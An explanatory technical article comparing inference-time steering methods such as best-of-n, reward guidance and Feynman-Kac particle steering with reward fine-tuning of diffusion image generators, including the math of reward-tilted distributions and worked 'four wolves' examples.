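# Inference-time steering and reward fine-tuning of image generators compared

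## What is being compared?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Two of the best known are Stable Diffusion and FLUX, whose makers have published model weights. Pretraining on a very large set of captioned images produces a base model whose pictures resemble its training data, but people want pictures that match the prompt and look good. Base models regularly fail at one or the other. For example, they may leave out one of the dogs in the prompt or put a hat on the wrong head.

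A reward is a number that measures how well a picture succeeds, and there are two ways to raise it. *Steering* leaves the generator's weights alone and changes how it samples each picture, which usually takes extra computation per picture. *Reward fine-tuning* changes the weights once, so that ordinary samples score higher from then on. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes the trade-off in its simplest form. Training takes a lot of computation once and adds none per image, while drawing N images and keeping the best needs no training but takes about N times as much computation for every image. Quality, variety and safety complicate the comparison, and following it requires some understanding of how these generators produce a picture.

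### From noise to picture

Most current image generators of this kind are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, give the common account. In training, a program takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + bₜ·ε

A larger t means more noise. The network receives the noisy image, the value of t and the prompt, and learns to predict the added noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats with the slightly cleaner result. Early steps determine the layout and late steps fill in detail. A flow model instead learns a velocity, the direction in which a noisy sample has to move to become a picture. Noise and velocity predictions can be converted into each other, so little here depends on which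 one a generator uses.

Every step needs at least one pass through the network, called a model evaluation, which is the usual unit for measuring the compute used in sampling. Early diffusion models took about 1,000 steps, but better numerical solvers need far fewer. Bhatnagar runs Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40 steps, and one image of 512 × 512 pixels takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Many generators run these steps on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels only at the end, so a half-finished picture has to be decoded before anyone can look at it.

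The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that initializes it. A different seed gives a different composition, and possibly a different number of animals, so one can search for a good seed. Researchers also use seeds to make comparisons fair. If the base model and the fine-tuned model start from the same noise, any difference between the two pictures comes from the weights. However, *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proves that two similar starting noises can lead to dissimilar images, and it shows visibly different pictures that came from tiny changes in the noise.

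With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image. A stochastic sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so one start can lead to many images. Lai and colleagues show that, with a perfect network and exact arithmetic, both samplers give the same distribution of images at every noise level, although the individual paths differ. The choice still matters here because several methods need the randomness. Copying a half-finished image is pointless with a deterministic sampler because both copies become the same image. The usual kind of reinforcement learning also works with the probability of each step, and a deterministic step has no useful probability. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods for flow models, therefore begin by making the sampler stochastic.

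At any step it is also possible to work out where the picture seems to be heading. Put the network's noise estimate ε̂ into the formula above, solve for the image, and the result is the clean-image estimate:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ

Many steering methods score an estimate of the clean image, because reward models are designed for finished images and this estimate is the closest substitute available during generation. But even the best possible estimate is only an average over all the clean images that could correspond to the noisy one. Early on, that average might include images with three wolves and images with five, in different positions, so the estimate is too blurry to count the wolves. The estimate sharpens later, but by then the layout is mostly settled.

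Some generators skip most of these steps. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a slow teacher's output in one or a few steps. Such a model needs little compute per image, which makes it practical to draw many candidates. A one-step model has no intermediate step at which to intervene, which leaves the starting noise to adjust. *ReNO* (2024) optimizes this noise in one-step models to increase a reward.

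### Guidance, the steering that almost everyone uses

One kind of steering is so common that people rarely think of it as steering. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training the program blanks out the prompt for a random share of the examples, typically a tenth, so that a single network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. At sampling time each step combines the two estimates:

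ε̂ = ω·ε(xₜ, prompt) + (1 − ω)·ε(xₜ, no prompt)

Setting ω = 1 gives the plain prompted model. A larger ω exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the picture usually follows the prompt more closely, and pictures for the same prompt become more alike. Guidance also takes two model evaluations per step instead of one, so the 40 steps above take 80 evaluations.

This complicates the comparison between steering and fine-tuning, because the "untouched" baseline normally uses guidance. Bhatnagar uses ω = 7 for the base model in the main comparisons, and Zhai and colleagues use 5. Raising ω alone can also increase reward. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that scores from HPSv2, a widely used preference model, rise with ω, and that for most prompts preference scores rise with colour saturation. A method that beats a weakly guided baseline on such a score may therefore do little more than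 make colours stronger.

### Where the rewards come from

Most rewards for images are preference models. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, summarize the recipe: people rank two or more images made from the same prompt, and a network learns to predict a single number that agrees with their rankings. The usual training loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(preferred image) − r(other image) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ),

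which shrinks as the preferred image pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores enters, so a score of 0.5 means nothing by itself. An example from Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, gives a feeling for the scale of one such model, ImageReward. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion v1.5 tends to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name, and the score is −0.52. After fine-tuning the model draws flowers and scores 1.12.

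| Reward | Input | What a high number stands for |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | prompt and image | people would rate the image a good answer to the prompt |
| PickScore | prompt and image | users would choose the image over another for the same prompt |
| HPSv2 | prompt and image | people would prefer the image overall |
| LAION aesthetic score | image only | the image is attractive |
| GenEval | image and a checklist from the prompt | objects, number, colours and positions are all right (1) or not (0) |

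The aesthetic score comes from a small network on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Unlike the other scores, it does not take the prompt as an input, as *ReNO* points out. A lovely picture of an empty lake can therefore score very well for a prompt about wolves. Preference models do take the prompt into account, but they combine looks, realism and fit to the prompt into one number, so readers can't tell which of the three caused a change in the score.

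Automatic checks avoid this by testing only simple properties, such as the number, position and colour of objects. GenEval has 553 prompts built from templates, such as a given number of one object or one object left of another, and uses an object detector to find the objects in each image. For a counting prompt, the number of confident detections must equal the number in the prompt, which is always two, three or four. For position, the program compares the centres of the two objects' bounding boxes. For colour, it cuts out the object, greys the background and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour. An image passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the procedure against human annotators, it agreed with them on 83% of images, not far below the 88% agreement between annotators.

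That was in 2023, and the generators have changed since. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments on eight generators. Compared with those judgments, GenEval's score was 2.4 points too high for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, and 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025. The detector was trained on COCO, an older set of photographs in which dining tables mostly appear from above with people or chairs around them, and it can miss a good table drawn some other way. GenEval also rejected 227 images made with *EPIC* (2026), a steering method for complicated prompts, but the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. That check used no human judges and covered only rejected images, so it could not reveal any that GenEval wrongly accepted. Still, both findings suggest that a generator could gain points on this reward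 by drawing tables that the detector recognizes, without drawing better tables.

Newer checks put questions to a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text. The method in *GenEval 2* uses one question for each element of the prompt ("how many wolves?") and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers, so one bad miscount lowers the whole score. A correct image outscores a wrong one 94.5% of the time with this method, compared with 92.4% for one yes/no question about the whole prompt. These checks also become outdated, though apparently more slowly.

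### Four wolves in a park

One prompt can serve as an example for most of the comparison. Fan and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion v1.5 for "Four wolves in the park" and got too few wolves. They then fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on ImageReward, and from the same seeds the tuned model added the missing wolves. This version of the model trained only on that prompt, over 20,000 of its own images, so the result is less general than it sounds. Recent generators would also rarely get four wolves wrong. In the human study by Kamath and colleagues, the four newest models got about 95% of GenEval's prompts right when a program first expanded the wording, though they still had difficulty with counting in the harder test, which goes up to seven. "Four wolves" can therefore stand for whatever number the base model tends to get wrong.

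Suppose the base model draws exactly four objects, as requested, in three images out of ten. The simplest remedy is best-of-n, which means generating several images and keeping the best. With eight independent images, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, although a person or program still has to identify it. If the base model succeeds only once in a hundred images, eight attempts produce a correct image only about 8% of the time, which makes a different remedy more attractive.

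Other methods push the sampling toward four wolves while it runs. Reward guidance nudges each step in the direction that improves the expected score. Particle methods such as FK Steering generate several pictures in parallel and copy the promising ones before they are finished. Noise optimization methods, which include DNO, ReNO and MIRA, adjust the noise until the finished picture scores well. Like best-of-n, these are all steering methods and leave the weights unchanged.

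Reward fine-tuning instead trains the model on a reward, such as one for counting, so that it needs no steering when it generates images. Reinforcement learning (DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT) has the model generate images and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Preference optimization (Diffusion-DPO, D3PO) learns from pairs of better and worse images and can work without a separate reward model. Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT, AlignProp) backpropagates the gradient of the reward through the sampling steps to update the weights. In theory, many steering and fine-tuning methods aim at the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model's distribution of images reweighted toward high reward.

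GenEval's detector covers the 80 object classes of COCO, which include dogs, sheep and bears but no wolves. A counting reward for this prompt would therefore need a detector that accepts any noun, or a vision-language model that can count.

### What a good method has to do

Whether inference-time steering or reward fine-tuning is better depends on several factors besides getting four wolves in the image, and these factors do not all favour the same method.

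- Per-image cost. Best-of-8 pays for eight pictures to deliver one. A fine-tuned model costs the same to run as the base model, plus its share of the training bill. Paying once in training for what would otherwise recur with every image is called amortization.
- Latency, or how long the user waits. Eight candidates can run side by side on eight graphics cards. Noise optimization cannot spread out like that, because each round starts from the result of the one before, and Zhai and colleagues use 50 rounds of a 100-step sampler.
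- Quality, as people judge it or as a held-out reward measures it, meaning a reward that nobody optimized. In the main comparisons Bhatnagar never lets the model that picks the best image also grade the result.
- Overoptimization. The measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Four grey smudges that a detector accepts as wolves would be a case of it.
- Variety. A model that always draws the same four wolves in the same row is always right and soon of little use.
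- Combination of rewards. Someone may want the right count and an attractive picture, and may want to change the balance between them later without starting over.
- Access. Best-of-n needs only finished images, so it works with a generator behind a company's interface. Fine-tuning needs the weights, or an owner who offers training as a service.
- Removability. Steering ends when somebody deletes the code that does it. A LoRA, a small set of added weights that many fine-tuning methods train in place of the full model, comes off easily if it is a separate file, and less easily once someone has merged it into the model and published only the result. For wolves this hardly matters. For a reward meant to keep a generator from producing abusive images, it may matter more than anything else on the list.

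## Do steering and fine-tuning aim at the same distribution?

Methods that target the same reward-tilted distribution still produce different distributions in practice, because sampling from it exactly usually takes too much computation and they approximate it in different ways.

### Where the target comes from

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model draws image x for some prompt, and q(x) the probability after steering or fine-tuning. A higher average reward is good, but if q moves very far from p, the results may stop looking like pictures. The usual compromise subtracts a penalty for moving away:

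J(q) = E_q[ r(x) ] − β·KL(q‖p)

E_q means the average over images from q. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log(q(x)/p(x)) ], is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when q often produces images that p rarely does. The number β sets the price of moving. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) works out the best q for β = 1, and the general case takes the same steps. First, put both terms under one average:

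J(q) = E_q[ r(x) − β·log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

Since r(x) equals β·log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β·E_q[ log( q(x) / (p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)) ) ]

The values p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting Z·p*(x) into the previous line gives

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖p*)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = p*, so the best possible q is p*, the reward-tilted distribution.

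In this example, the base model draws exactly four wolves in three images out of ten, and most of those wolves are clumsily drawn. At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) for rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing each by Z gives the tilted probabilities.

| Kind of image | Reward | Base model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
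|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong number of wolves | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| four clumsy wolves | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| four good wolves | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.91 |

A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model and shifts more probability to the images with the highest reward. Tilting only reweights images the base model can already generate, so an image with probability zero under the base model stays at zero for any β.

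Without the KL penalty, the base probabilities stop mattering, and the best q draws only four good wolves, or even a single highest-scoring image. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself creates the pressure to collapse, so a KL term only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. Plain AlignProp has no KL term, and its output depends on when training stops. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, found that AlignProp mostly ended in unrecognizable images even with a KL penalty, so they compared earlier checkpoints.

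### How fine-tuning can miss part of the target

Fine-tuning with the penalty adjusts the weights to increase J, which by the last line of the derivation is the same as reducing KL(q‖p*), the reverse KL divergence. This divergence averages over the model's own images, so a good kind of image that the model never generates is missing from the average. The forward divergence, KL(p*‖q), averages over the target's images and becomes infinite if the model never generates one of those kinds.

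For this reason, reverse KL is often called mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of similar, probable images. *TMPO* (2026) says it lets a model collapse to one mode without penalty, which is slightly too strong. Suppose that p* shows the wolves in snow half the time and on grass the other half, and that a fine-tuned model draws only snow. The reverse KL divergence is then log 2, about 0.69, which lowers J by 0.69β. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.01 for the aesthetic score, where their images score between roughly 5.5 and 8. At that setting, losing half of the good images lowers J by about 0.007 points, which could easily be too little to affect training.

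The exact optimum is still p*, which includes both the snow and grass modes. Modes go missing when training stops short of the optimum or the network cannot represent it. Reverse KL may even have an advantage over forward KL. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book mainly about language models, explains that reverse KL can move one mode toward the target and leave the others alone, while forward KL can pull probability away from what the model had already learned.

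Calculating q(x) for a finished image also takes a lot of compute in a diffusion model, so fine-tuning methods usually compare the new and old models at each denoising step and add up the differences. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) proves that using this sum as a naive penalty leads to a biased version of p*, because fine-tuning does not change how often each starting noise comes up. Some starts may nearly always lead to three wolves. The true target would give these starts less weight, but fine-tuning can only change which images the model produces from each start.

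The bias disappears if the sampler adds so much fresh noise early on that the final image no longer depends on the start. *Adjoint Matching* calls this a memoryless schedule. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) cautions that such heavy noise can weaken the training signal when the number of steps is limited, and that implementations have to cap it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) points out that the usual penalty on changes in a flow model's velocity applies even to changes that leave the distribution of finished images the same. Its method keeps that penalty for stability and adds a term that acts on the generated images as a group.

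Some fine-tuning methods aim at p* more directly. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) does so without differentiating the reward, though its test is a two-dimensional mixture whose exact answer is known. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the idea behind Diffusion-DPO, builds the target into its loss. It starts by solving the formula for p* for the reward:

r(x) = β·log( p*(x)/p(x) ) + β·log Z

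The loss for training a preference model uses only the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels when both images answer the same prompt. DPO then puts the model q that it is training in place of p*:

−log σ( β·log(q(x₁)/p(x₁)) − β·log(q(x₂)/p(x₂)) )

Here x₁ is the image people preferred. As a check, the table's values at β = 1 give log(0.39/0.25) − log(0.40/0.70) ≈ 1, which is the difference in reward between clumsy wolves and the wrong number of wolves. If people's choices follow this formula and there are enough varied pairs, the best q is again p*. Diffusion-DPO has to estimate the log-probabilities from denoising errors, which adds an approximation.

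### How steering approximates the target

Steering needs to know, at every step, how promising a half-finished image is. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the exact quantity:

h(xₜ) = E[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ ]

The function h(xₜ) is the average of exp(r/β) over the clean images x₀ that the noisy image xₜ could still become. At each noise level, the tilted distribution is the base distribution multiplied by h and rescaled. A sampler that could compute h would therefore only need to push each step in the direction that increases log h. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) treats classifier guidance, particle methods and sampling with a learned value function as different approximations of this ideal process.

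Gradient guidance usually replaces the average, h, with a single evaluation, exp(r(x̂₀)/β), where x̂₀ is the clean-image estimate. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to end up with the wrong number of wolves (reward 0) or with four good ones (reward 2), and β = 0.25. Then h is (1 + 2,981)/2 = 1,491, and β·log h is 1.83, close to the 2 it would be if success were certain. The clean-image estimate blends the two outcomes, and a reward model could give the blend almost any score.

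Particle methods correct such errors by weighting several half-finished images and copying the better ones. Kim and colleagues built DAS, which combines particles with guidance. It multiplies the estimated reward by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 during sampling, so that unreliable early estimates have little effect. They prove that averages over the weighted particles approach the averages under p* as the number of particles grows, provided that the reward and its gradient are bounded and some technical conditions hold. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of particles. They recommend 4 to 16 particles, but the theorem does not guarantee how accurate the averages will be with so few. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, cite proofs that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards. The proofs come from a line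 of work that includes *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026).

Best-of-n does not aim at p*. Drawing four images from the base model in the table and keeping the best gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, which no single β reproduces. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. If good wolves scored 20 instead of 2, these probabilities would stay the same, while p* at β = 1 would consist almost entirely of good wolves. Best-of-n also stays fairly close to the base model. It can make no image more than n times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base model stays below log n.

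Most baselines already use classifier-free guidance, whose target distribution is less certain. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) point out in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* that guidance moves away from the true distribution of images for a prompt, and that nobody has settled which distribution it samples instead. They prove the narrower result that guidance lowers the average of 1/P(class | image), which becomes very large when some images hardly fit the requested class. The starting distribution in a comparison that uses a guided baseline is therefore not quite the p in the derivation.

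### A test with a known answer

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible images, so Kim and colleagues also compared the families on points in a plane. Their base model generates a mixture of Gaussians, which looks like several separate clouds. One reward, −X²/100 − Y², strongly favours points near the horizontal axis and depends only weakly on where along the axis they lie. The other, −X² − (Y − 1)²/10, mainly favours points near the vertical axis. In both cases p* has several modes, and samples from it are available for comparison.

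Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation of the reward each missed some of the modes. Gradient guidance produced samples with low rewards. DAS found all the modes and had the smallest earth mover's distance to the target, which is the average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. A test on a three-dimensional spiral gave a similar result. These are small problems chosen by DAS's developers, but they show that fine-tuning and steering can miss the same target in different ways.

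Another experiment suggests that reverse KL only partly explains the missing modes. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on the same kind of objective. Two started from the pretrained model and two from random weights, and one of each pair also received the gradient of the target's log-density. Only the network that had this gradient and started from random weights found every mode. Their explanation is that a pretrained model at first produces only samples from its old distribution, so it may never sample some parts of the new one. Starting from random weights is hardly practical for a large image generator.

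### Why guidance overshoots

Dandapanthula and Boffi studied guidance in a case that can be solved by hand, where the base distribution is a single Gaussian and the reward is minus the squared distance to a chosen point a. At each step, their sampler draws k possible finished images from the current state and averages exp(r/β) over them to estimate h. They call these draws particles, but "lookahead samples" is a clearer name because the sampler does not copy or drop them. With this reward and k = 1, the average push is the same as the push from guidance with the clean-image estimate.

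Write s for the base variance in some direction divided by β. The theorem for one lookahead sample then compares as follows with the exact tilt:

| | Exact tilt | One lookahead sample |
|---|---|---|
| share of the way that the mean moves toward a | 2s/(1 + 2s) | √(πs)·e⁻ˢ·erfi(√s) |
| remaining share of the base variance | 1/(1 + 2s) | e⁻²ˢ |

(The function erfi is a standard integral related to the integral of the bell curve.) In one test, the base variance is 0.5 and β = 1/3, so s = 1.5. The exact tilt moves the mean 75% of the way to a, the point with the highest reward, and keeps a quarter of the variance. Guidance with one lookahead sample moves the mean about 123% of the way, past a, and keeps only 5% of the variance. The base model is perfect and the reward is simple, so some overoptimization comes from the approximation alone.

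More lookahead samples help surprisingly little. The distance between the results with k samples and with one grows no faster than √(log k), so going from 8 samples to 64 raises this limit by only about 40%, at eight times the cost. The remedy they propose is to weaken the guidance while the finished image is still uncertain. With t running from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, their damped schedule replaces the guidance strength 1/β with

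1/(β + 2vₜ), where vₜ = σ²t² / (t² + (1 − t)²σ²)

and σ² is the base variance. The quantity vₜ measures how much the finished image can still vary. In the test above, guidance begins at a quarter of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the schedule gives exactly the right tilt and needs no extra model evaluations. A smaller constant strength cannot do this. Real images are not Gaussian, so σ becomes a setting to tune, and on FLUX.1 the two researchers used values between 0.05 and 0.15.

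The FLUX.1 images fit the theory. With a reward for making one corner brighter than the rest, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept him. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance left the fox orange against a blue background. These comparisons used a handful of prompts with four images per setting, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

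Damping does not help guidance choose between modes. Lookahead samples usually stay in the mode that the image is already heading for, so a better mode far away has almost no influence. Dandapanthula and Boffi give an example with two equally likely clouds of points, where the reward is lower by R in one of them. A sample from the exact tilted distribution falls in the higher-reward cloud with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)). Gradient guidance lands there half the time, however many lookahead samples it uses, because the reward is constant within each cloud and its gradient is therefore zero. Drawing n guided samples and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a sample from that cloud with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

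The flat reward makes this an extreme example, and with a smooth reward their guidance did move samples toward the right cloud. But a detector that counts wolves and returns 0 or 1 is also a flat reward. Best-of-n corrects the choice of mode, but it overshoots the tilted distribution when n is large. If R/β = 2, the tilted distribution gives the rewarded mode a probability of 88%. Best-of-n nearly matches this with three samples and exceeds it with eight, at 99.6%. Guidance's weakness at choosing between modes may also explain why it scored poorly in the test by Kim and colleagues, even though it overshoots within a single mode.

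Dandapanthula and Boffi tried mode selection on FLUX.1 with a prompt for a diner whose neon sign reads "ECLIPSE DINER". A vision-language model supplied the reward and also graded the results, as the average probability that "ECLIPSE" was clearly legible:

| Sampling | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| no reward guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| guidance, one lookahead sample | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| guidance, eight lookahead samples | 0.78 | 0.91 |
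| damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.91 |

When only one image was generated, ordinary guidance made it worse, but picking the best of 16 brought all four methods to about the same level. Small differences mean little here because the test covers one prompt and 20 images per method, and the version with eight lookahead samples ran at half the nominal guidance strength of the other two guided versions.

### The quantity behind both families

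The function h also connects steering to fine-tuning. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods amount to training a network on a loss of this form:

‖ s_new(xₜ) − ( s_base(xₜ) + Ψ(xₜ) ) ‖²

Here s is the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, computed from the network's noise or velocity prediction. The ideal Ψ is the gradient of log h, the same push that exact steering needs. Steering estimates this push again for every image, while fine-tuning trains the network to include it in its ordinary output. The full loss also weights each step and, in some methods, includes a term that keeps each updated model close to the previous version.

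The main difference between the methods is how they estimate Ψ. ReFL and VGG-Flow use the reward's gradient at the clean-image estimate, so they have the same early errors as gradient guidance. Reinforcement-learning methods such as DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO need only the reward's value. They add random noise at a step, finish the image, and make that noise more likely if the reward is high. The resulting estimate is correct on average, but any single one is very noisy, especially near the end of sampling. In a two-dimensional test, Lee and colleagues found that a slightly biased estimate can beat an unbiased one when computation is limited.

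They used this analysis to redistribute computation across the steps of TempFlow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The new version reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the original's training compute, though they read the original's results off a published graph rather than rerunning it. The redesigned methods can still overoptimize the reward.

Methods that share a loss can still aim at different distributions. Some multiply Ψ by a different factor at each step, which can move the solution away from p*. The framework also covers versions of reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, which do not aim at p*. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not fit the formula exactly, and Diffusion-DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferences, falls outside it.

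## How does each method work, and what access does it need?

Some methods only score finished images. Others use partly generated images, differentiate the reward or change the generator's weights, so they need more access to the generator or the reward.

### Best-of-n

The user runs the generator n times on the same prompt with different seeds, scores every finished image and keeps

x* = the image xᵢ with the largest r(xᵢ, prompt).

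A softer version of best-of-n comes closer to the reward-tilted distribution. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as importance sampling, which picks one of the n images at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). If four images have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, this method picks the best one 61% of the time, while best-of-n always picks it.

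The candidate images can also come from different wordings of the prompt. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimarães and Perona (2026) had a language model rewrite each prompt several times, kept the seed fixed and chose among the resulting images.

Best-of-n completes every candidate, even one that has obviously gone wrong after a quarter of the steps, but it needs only finished images and reward scores.

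### Reward-gradient guidance

At each denoising step, the reward model scores the clean-image estimate x̂₀. Backpropagation then shows how a small change in the noisy image xₜ would change the score, and the sampler shifts the noise estimate accordingly:

ε̂ ← ε̂ − bₜ·w·∇r( x̂₀(xₜ) )

The gradient is with respect to xₜ, and bₜ is the amount of noise at that step. With w = 1/β, this is the usual approximation to the exact tilt. x̂₀ depends on xₜ through the denoising network, so the gradient has to pass through both the reward model and the generator.

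*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this step with ready-made networks, such as one that divides a picture into labelled regions, and adds two refinements. Backward guidance improves x̂₀ directly with gradient steps that do not pass through the generator, then converts the improvement into a change in the noise estimate. Self-recurrence adds noise to the result to return it to the previous noise level, then repeats the step. It was added because guidance alone often produced strange artifacts. In one example, the picture fits its region map more naturally as repetitions increase from 1 to 4 to 10. Each repetition needs another model evaluation.

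*Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses the same algorithm to generate crystals, rather than images, that meet given constraints.

Guidance requires intermediate states, a differentiable reward and gradients through the generator. The sampler can be deterministic or stochastic. Dandapanthula and Boffi's damped schedule, a recent improvement, has the same requirements.

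### Feynman-Kac steering

Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced, avoids gradients by choosing among half-finished images. It works as follows:

1. Start k particles from different noise.
2. At a few chosen steps, compute each particle's clean-image estimate and its reward, r̂.
3. Convert the rewards into weights G, which the method calls potentials.
4. Draw k particles from the current ones with replacement, with probabilities proportional to G. Good particles may appear several times and poor ones disappear.
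5. Continue denoising. The sampler's fresh noise makes identical copies develop into different images.
6. Score the finished images. In their main comparison, Singhal and colleagues report the image with the highest reward.

The potentials along a path have to multiply to exp(r(x₀)/β), so that the particles approach the reward-tilted distribution as k grows. Many choices satisfy this condition, and Singhal and colleagues compare three:

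- Difference: G = exp((r̂ now − r̂ before)/β), which favours particles whose estimated reward is rising.
- Max: G = exp((highest r̂ so far)/β).
- Sum: G = exp((sum of all r̂ so far)/β).

For max and sum, the last potential divides out the earlier ones to make the product correct. Setting every potential except the last to 1 gives the importance sampling described above.

The choice of potential matters when there are only a few particles. ImageReward scores range from −2 to 2, so a particle that reaches 2 early cannot improve further, and the difference potential then gives it a low weight. The max potential avoids this problem and produced images that followed prompts better in the reported tests, but it also made the surviving particles more alike.

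Their standard setting for images uses four particles, 1/β = 10 and 100 steps, and resamples after every 20 steps. This strongly favors pictures with high estimated rewards. Suppose four unfinished wolf pictures have estimated rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 at the first resampling. Their weights are 2.7, 7.4, 55 and 148, so the highest-scoring picture gets 2.8 of the four places on average and the lowest-scoring gets 0.05. An early error in the estimate can therefore eliminate a good picture permanently.

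One can get better estimates with more compute, either by finishing several images from each particle and averaging exp(r), which estimates h directly, or by training a network to predict the reward from a noisy image.

FK steering requires intermediate states, reward scores and a stochastic sampler. The reward can be a yes/no check or a non-differentiable program.

### DAS: particles with guidance

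DAS, the method of Kim and colleagues, resamples particles as FK steering does, but it draws each next state from a normal distribution whose mean the reward's gradient has shifted:

xₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ(xₜ) + σₜ²·(λₜ₋₁/β)·∇r̂(xₜ), σₜ² )

Here μ(xₜ) is the base model's predicted mean, σₜ² is the variance of the sampler's fresh noise, and λ is the factor that rises from 0 to 1. The weight for resampling is

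w = [ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / m(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ] · exp( (λₜ₋₁·r̂(xₜ₋₁) − λₜ·r̂(xₜ)) / β ),

where p is the base model's probability for the step and m is the probability under the guided distribution. The first factor lowers the weight of a particle that got where it is only because guidance pushed it there. The second resembles FK's difference potential, with estimated rewards that count more as sampling proceeds.

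Kim and colleagues increase λ by the rule (1 + γ)ʲ − 1, where j counts the steps so far. With 100 steps and a γ of about 0.007, λ reaches 0.41 halfway through and 1 at the end, so both the guidance and the selection are weak early on. Kim and colleagues prove that this tempering never increases their upper bound on the method's asymptotic variance.

According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), DAS takes its guided step from an earlier particle method, the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, and adds tempering. Other methods now use DAS as a component. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it with the reward log(1 − g(x)), where g is high for images the user wants to avoid.

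DAS has the most requirements of the steering methods here. It needs intermediate states, gradients through the generator, reward scores and gradients, and a stochastic sampler. Newer particle methods mostly change the search procedure. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* organizes the search as a tree, and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the reward tilt to the whole denoising path, for both image generators and diffusion language models.

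### Progressive Seed Pruning

FK steering keeps the number of particles constant. Progressive Seed Pruning (PSP), from Guimarães and Perona, starts with more seeds than its compute budget allows it to finish. It scores their clean-image estimates at fixed points and drops the lowest-scoring seeds, without copying any of those that remain.

By default, a budget equal to N complete images pays for 2N seeds during the first quarter of the steps, N seeds during the second quarter and N/2 during the second half. For N = 4, this means 8, 4 and 2 seeds, and the total adds up:

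¼·8 + ¼·4 + ½·2 = 4 complete images' worth of steps.

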